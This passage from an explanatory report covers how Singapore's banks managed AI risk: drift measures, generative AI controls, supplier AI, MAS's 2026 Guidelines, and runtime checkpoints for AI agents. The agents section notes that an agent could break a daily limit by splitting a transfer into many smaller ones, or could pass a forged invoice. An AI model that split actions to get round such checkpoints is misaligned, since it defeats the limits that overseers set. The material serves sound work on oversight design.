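du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the rule ignores the number of bands and the size of the sample. With ten equal bands and only 100 current payments, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 when nothing has changed. With 10,000 payments, the figure is about 0.0009. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in large samples they detect changes too small to matter. In one example with 100,000 customers, a test rejected stability when the share of men rose from 50% to 50.5%. Despite its faults, the PSI remains the main tool in industry, according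 to *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), which proposes thresholds based on statistical theory and a correction for monitoring many features at once.

A high PSI also does not by itself show that a model has become worse. *CredWise* (2026) compared loan data from 2018 with data from 2007 to 2016. The PSI for borrowers' use of their revolving credit, such as credit cards, was 0.33, well above the usual threshold for a substantial change. It cautions against inferring deterioration from this drift alone, and considers the drift together with the model's actual errors.

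The MAS paper seems to misclassify a measure of drift. Its annex distinguishes data drift, a change in the distribution of the data, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and what the model predicts. MAS then calls the Characteristic Stability Index (CSI) a common measure of concept drift, but the CSI measures data drift, one input at a time. Burning Cost's tutorial *Part 5* explains that the CSI is the Population Stability Index (PSI) formula applied to a single input. *Types of Performance Monitoring*, documentation from the statistical software company SAS, likewise describes a "Characteristic report" that detects shifts in input variables.

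For example, suppose 20% of card payments go to overseas websites when the bank trains the model, and the same share do a year later, but the fraud rate among them rises from 1% to 5%. The CSI for that feature is zero because the share has not changed, yet the model now underestimates the risk of these payments. To detect this, the bank has to compare predicted fraud with actual fraud. A bank that relied on the annex and tracked only the CSI could miss the drift it was trying to find.

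### Failures and updates

The banks generally had contingency standards for AI, particularly for high-risk or critical functions. They regularly reviewed and tested their contingency plans, which set out fallback options such as another system or a manual process. A few banks may also have had kill switches, which deactivate mission-critical AI, such as AI used for trading, when it exceeds the bank's risk tolerance. Switching off the fraud model would stop wrongful blocks but also let fraud through, so the bank would need a replacement ready. Simple rules, such as holding large payments to new recipients, might be enough for a few hours.

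Banks also revalidated AI after launch, more often and more intensively for critical uses. Most banks required control functions to approve significant changes in advance. Switching to a new type of model might require a full revalidation, while retraining the same model on recent data might require only a performance check. Version control covered data, settings and trained parameters as well as code, so that a bank could return to an earlier version if an update went wrong.

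Fraud models need frequent updates because criminals change their methods to avoid detection. Some banks therefore let certain models update automatically, and called them "dynamic AI". Developers had to justify the automatic updates and define what could change. For example, a bank might allow automatic retraining on new data but no change to the model's design or settings. Banks also required extra data checks and stricter alert thresholds for these models.

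These limits do not remove all the risk, because many small updates can add up to a large change. If recall falls by half a percentage point a week, it will drop from 80% to 70% in 20 weeks, but a check that compares each version only with the previous one may never raise an alarm. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with the one its validators last approved, using the same recent payments for both.

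## How did the banks handle generative AI and outside suppliers, and what does MAS expect now?

Generated summaries are harder to mark as right or wrong than fraud scores, most of which a bank can eventually check against what happened. In mid-2024 most banks limited generative AI to helping staff and making internal work more efficient, and kept it out of direct customer service unless a human was in the loop. MAS found banks exploring its use to spot emerging risks in text, summarise customer conversations, and draft marketing material and investment analyses. They were also exploring copilots, assistants that help staff write code or find answers in internal documents.

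The banks felt they could learn the technology's limits this way while keeping potential harm small. The protection is only partial, because an employee who trusts a wrong answer may pass it on to a customer.

### Why generative AI is harder to control

MAS names four difficulties, starting with uncertain output. A generative model can hallucinate, that is, produce false statements that read like true ones, and its complexity makes its behaviour hard to predict. The banks worried about this most when a use was high-risk or customer-facing.

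Generative AI is also harder to test, because a summary may have no agreed correct version to compare it with and testers cannot foresee every input or output. If each word of a 100-word summary had just ten plausible options, the summary could be written in 10^100 ways.

Banks often trained their conventional AI themselves but got most of their generative models from outside suppliers, who might not reveal what data they had used or how thoroughly they had tested. Established methods for explaining generative AI's output and assessing its fairness are also lacking, and the suppliers' secrecy makes both tasks harder. SHAP can divide a fraud score among a few features, but a summary has no single score to divide. A bank can compare wrongful blocks between age groups by counting them, whereas someone has to judge whether summaries make, say, older customers' complaints seem less serious than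 they were.

### The banks' controls

Most banks had set rules for pilots, typically limiting how long they ran and how many people used them. A pilot could also have success criteria and close monitoring of its output. The limits on time and users reduce the harm a pilot can do, but they also make rare failures harder to find. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, a pilot that produces 500 answers has about a 61% chance of producing no serious errors (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

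One bank wrote separate development and validation guidelines for each common type of task, such as summarising, extracting information and answering questions. This makes sense because the tasks fail in different ways. A summary can leave out the main point, while a tool that extracts an account number can get one digit wrong.

Most banks also filtered the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter might reject abusive requests or replace a customer's name with a placeholder. An output filter might remove personal information, or send a biased answer to a person or another AI model for review. Such filters would not catch a polite, unbiased answer that gave the wrong interest rate.

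Banks protected confidential data by running models in a private cloud, whose computers are not shared with other organisations, or by running open-source models on their own servers. They also limited how sensitive the data in these tools could be. Private hosting reduces the risk of a leak but does not make the models' answers more accurate.

For accuracy, banks were exploring retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which bases answers on documents that the bank has chosen. Suppose an employee asks what it costs to close a fixed deposit early. The system works in four steps:

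1. It turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in the bank's documents.
2. It looks for passages whose vectors are similar to the question's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
3. It gives the closest passages to the language model, with an instruction to answer from them.
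4. It shows the answer with links to the passages, so that the employee can check it.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for a passage about deposit fees is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.96. A passage about staff holidays with the vector (0.8, −0.6) has a cosine of 0 with the question, so the system leaves it out.

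MAS warns that hallucinations can still occur. The model may leave out an exception stated in the passage or fill a gap with something it learned in training. The passage may also be out of date, such as last year's fee schedule, which would make the answer wrong even though it matches its source. Employees also have to open the links to check an answer against its source.

Some banks built components, such as retrieval systems, that they reused across many tools. Another possible component is a separate model that estimates how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. Reuse saves money and lets a bank test each component more thoroughly, but a fault in a shared component will affect every tool that uses it.

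### Testing a complaint summariser

MAS uses the example of a tool that summarises customer complaints to show why a bank needs its own test data. A model may do well on public summarisation tests, which often use material such as news articles, but do badly on complaints. The bank's complaints are not public, so the model was probably not trained on them, and they may mention services that only this bank offers. The bank can build a test set from its own records, or have experts write good summaries of past complaints to compare with the model's.

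The more advanced banks tested at three levels. A standalone assessment covers the model by itself, usually with public data or published results. A functional assessment covers how well the model performs the bank's own task, in this case summarising the complaints it receives. An end-to-end assessment covers the whole system, which may contain several models.

The whole system can perform worse than any of its parts. Suppose a filter removes personal details from complaints, the model summarises them, and another model sends each summary to a department. The filter leaves the important facts intact in 95% of complaints, the model summarises 90% of those correctly, and 95% of the correct summaries reach the right department. At those rates, the system handles only about 81% of complaints properly (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). The filter might, for instance, delete the name of a savings product because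 it looks like a person's name, and testing the model on unfiltered complaints would not reveal that error.

Banks also used these test sets to monitor tools after launch and to evaluate newer models. Results from a small test set can be misleading. If the current model fails on 20 of 200 complaints and a new one fails on 16, the difference could easily be due to chance. Larger test sets need more expert summaries, which are expensive, so a bank has to decide how small an improvement it needs to detect.

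### AI from outside suppliers

Most banks applied the controls for their own AI to third-party AI as far as they could. The main obstacle was again that suppliers disclosed too little, sometimes to protect trade secrets. Banks were exploring compensatory testing, which means running their own tests to make up for what suppliers do not disclose.

Suppose a bank buys a tool that compares a customer's face with the photo on an identity card, and the supplier will not describe the photos used to train it. The bank can test the tool on volunteers from different ethnic groups. If the tool wrongly rejects 1% of one group and 4% of another, the bank has found a serious bias without seeing the training data. But the bank still does not know the cause, and it cannot test for problems nobody has thought of.

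The supplier may also change the product after the test. Most banks had arranged for suppliers to tell them about new versions, but MAS notes that a supplier may not mention a change it considers immaterial. Such a change can still matter to the bank. For example, an update that shortens summaries may drop the transaction dates that complaints staff need. Rerunning a fixed set of tests every week would give the bank some protection.

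Banks were also updating their contracts with new clauses, which could cover performance guarantees, data protection, the right to audit the supplier, and notice before the supplier added AI to a product the bank already used. A large bank can probably get such terms from a small software firm, but a small bank may have little chance of getting them from a major AI developer. Banks also surveyed suppliers about whether their products contained AI and how they managed its risks. Surveys are inexpensive, but the bank has to trust the supplier's answers.

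Backup plans for third-party AI also covered the possibility that a supplier would stop supporting its product. If the backup is a second system, the bank should check what it runs on, because two suppliers may have built their products on the same underlying model.

MAS calls the wider version of this problem concentration risk. Suppose five banks use five unrelated models, each of which fails on 1% of days. The chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If the banks all use the same model, the chance is 1%. A single bank can do little about this and may not know which models the others use. A supervisor could find out by comparing the banks' AI inventories, if these recorded the underlying models, but MAS does not propose this in the 2024 paper.

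### From good practices to expectations

In December 2024, MAS was considering issuing guidance. It published this guidance as draft Guidelines on 13 November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026. The draft gave institutions 12 months to implement everything, according to the law firm Linklaters.

On 20 March 2026, before it had finished the Guidelines, MAS published a toolkit to help institutions put such controls into practice. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* reports that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital markets firms and others developed it. The toolkit therefore draws on kinds of firm that the 2024 review left out. Its handbook covers oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the infrastructure and skills institutions need, according to FinTech Global's *MAS launches AI risk handbook for financial firms*. The handbook comes with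 case studies from financial firms. Four days later, the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI, which Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes alongside the toolkit.

MAS issued the final Guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four key expectations: institutions should have clear accountability for overseeing AI risks, manage those risks across the AI life cycle, manage the risks from third-party AI, and apply the Guidelines in proportion to risk.

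The draft contained more detail. MAS asked the industry ten questions about it. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), a trade body with about 150 member firms, reproduced them in its reply. The table compares what MAS saw in 2024 with what it later proposed or issued. MAS may have changed some details of the draft before October.

| Subject | Reviewed banks in mid-2024 | Guidelines |
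|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Most kept a central record of their AI | Draft: an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all AI use |
| Risk rating | Most considered impact, complexity and reliance | Draft: the same three dimensions |
| Oversight across functions | A number of banks had a forum | Draft: a dedicated committee if overall AI risk is material |
| Life cycle | Most had baseline standards for all AI | Final: manage risks across the whole life cycle |
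| Suppliers' AI | Most extended their own controls to it where practicable | Final: institutions are accountable for it |
| Board and senior management | The paper assigned them no specific tasks | Final: effective oversight, with clear accountabilities |
| AI agents | The paper gave no specific guidance | Final: covered by the Guidelines |

Practices that MAS had seen at some banks became expectations for insurers, fund managers and payment firms as well. The biggest addition concerns the board's role. In 2024 MAS wrote that good governance helps a bank's board and senior management oversee AI, but it did not set out what they should do. Tan reports that under the Guidelines, their oversight includes setting a clear risk appetite, management frameworks, policies and procedures. Risk appetite is the amount of risk an institution is willing to accept. For example, a board might decide that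 no AI may reject a loan application without human review. Developers would have a clear limit to work within, and directors would find it harder to argue after a failure that AI was a technical matter outside their responsibility.

ASIFMA thought the draft's duties for boards were too detailed. It wanted boards to set the overall strategy and risk appetite and leave the rest to committees and senior managers. That is reasonable, as long as the managers tell the board when the institution exceeds its limits.

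### The cost of compliance

Several commentators expected the Guidelines to be expensive to implement. Conventus Law considered the draft generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but likely to require major compliance work. The research consultancy Verdantix supports the proposal in *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry*, but warns that some institutions may find it difficult and expensive to implement.

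ASIFMA made the most detailed case. It argued that a full inventory entry for every use of AI would be an immense burden and could discourage firms from adopting AI at all. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a few basic fields for the rest. It also saw no need for a new committee where an existing one would do, and doubted that every system could have a true kill switch. ASIFMA represents the firms that would bear these costs, and it gives no figures for the costs. Its proposal for shorter entries is still sensible, because a bank with thousands of minor AI features may keep better records of the important ones if it can record less about the rest. The basic entry would need to include the purpose and the owner, or the bank could not tell when a minor use had become a major one.

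One of ASIFMA's objections is to using complexity as a main dimension of risk. Most of its members argued that a simple model can do serious harm to customers, while a complex internal tool may do very little. Of the two invented tools rated earlier, the fraud model and the document summariser both get a 3 if the bank uses the highest score across the three dimensions. Without complexity, the fraud model still gets a 3 but the summariser gets a 1, which seems closer to the harm each could do.

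Complexity still matters, because when a bank cannot predict how a tool will fail, its estimate of the tool's impact is less certain. ASIFMA would keep complexity as a secondary factor that can adjust a rating, which would probably be enough to account for this uncertainty.

ASIFMA asked MAS to cover only AI that an institution buys, and to leave out AI that a supplier uses in its own work. If a bank's law firm uses AI to search documents, the bank can hardly validate the law firm's software. MAS does not seem to have accepted the narrower scope. Institutions are accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A customer who loses money because of an AI error will not care who wrote the software, and the bank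 chose the supplier. But accountability does not give the bank any more information about the supplier's model. Much will therefore depend on how much testing MAS considers sufficient.

MAS addresses the worry about cost through proportionality. Tan reports that institutions should decide how best to meet the expectations according to the nature and scale of their AI use, and that MAS said consultation respondents strongly supported this approach. A fund manager whose staff use one purchased summariser should therefore need to do far less than a bank with 200 models. But the fund manager has to work out for itself how much less, and it may have nobody who knows how. ASIFMA asked for templates for smaller firms for this reason.

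MAS also gave institutions more time. They should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the Guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6, on life cycle controls and capabilities, by 7 October 2028. ASIFMA had accepted 12 months if MAS supplied checklists and templates, but had also asked MAS to consider phasing in the requirements. The order is sensible, because a bank has to know what AI it has and how risky that AI is before deciding how thoroughly to test it.

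### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with some independence and may take actions, such as making a payment, as well as produce text. By July 2026 financial firms often used agents to review documents, produce structured assessments and create more personalised insights for customers, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Firms had thus moved beyond the copilots of 2024, but there are no figures for how many of Singapore's banks use agents or how much those banks let agents do alone.

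AI agents weaken the banks' main safeguard from 2024, the human in the loop, because they can act faster than people can check their actions. In July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper on this problem, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the paper mainly proposes checkpoints that verify and record each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The checkpoints compare the action with the agent's mandate and risk limits. Firms have tested the framework in payments and treasury operations, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice, but Xinhua reports no results.

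Suppose a bank allows an agent to move up to $1 million a day between the bank's own accounts. If the agent proposes to send $1.2 million to an outside company, the checkpoint blocks the transfer because both the amount and the recipient break the rules. The limit has to apply to the daily total, or the agent could exceed it with 20 transfers of $60,000. Even a well-designed checkpoint can only enforce rules that someone has written down. If another agent may pay supplier invoices of up to $50,000, a forged invoice for $40,000 could pass.

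Customers' own agents create a different problem. In November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, warned consumers not to give AI agents the login details for their financial accounts, because safeguards were still too weak (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank, and may be able to do anything the customer can. MAS plans to develop a common "know your agent" protocol for agents and financial institutions to exchange trusted information. A bank could then, for example, let an agent read a balance but not make a transfer. The day before Chia's warning, Gan Kim Yong, the chairman of MAS, named safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for finance, according to MAS's summary of his speech (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

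Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, argues for strict limits on AI agents that manage clients' money. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) quotes him asking why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. The comparison is a good starting point, but the same boundaries may not be enough. A portfolio manager makes a limited number of trades a day and can lose a licence for misconduct, while an agent may repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts within minutes.

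ASIFMA thought the draft Guidelines still relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning, and asked for more guidance on systems in which several agents work together. Errors can build up in such systems. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, all five will be right only about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904), assuming their errors are independent. It is also unclear whether a bank should list five agents that run on one model as one inventory entry or five. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. MAS could still issue that guidance before October 2028, the deadline for institutions to put the life cycle controls in place.
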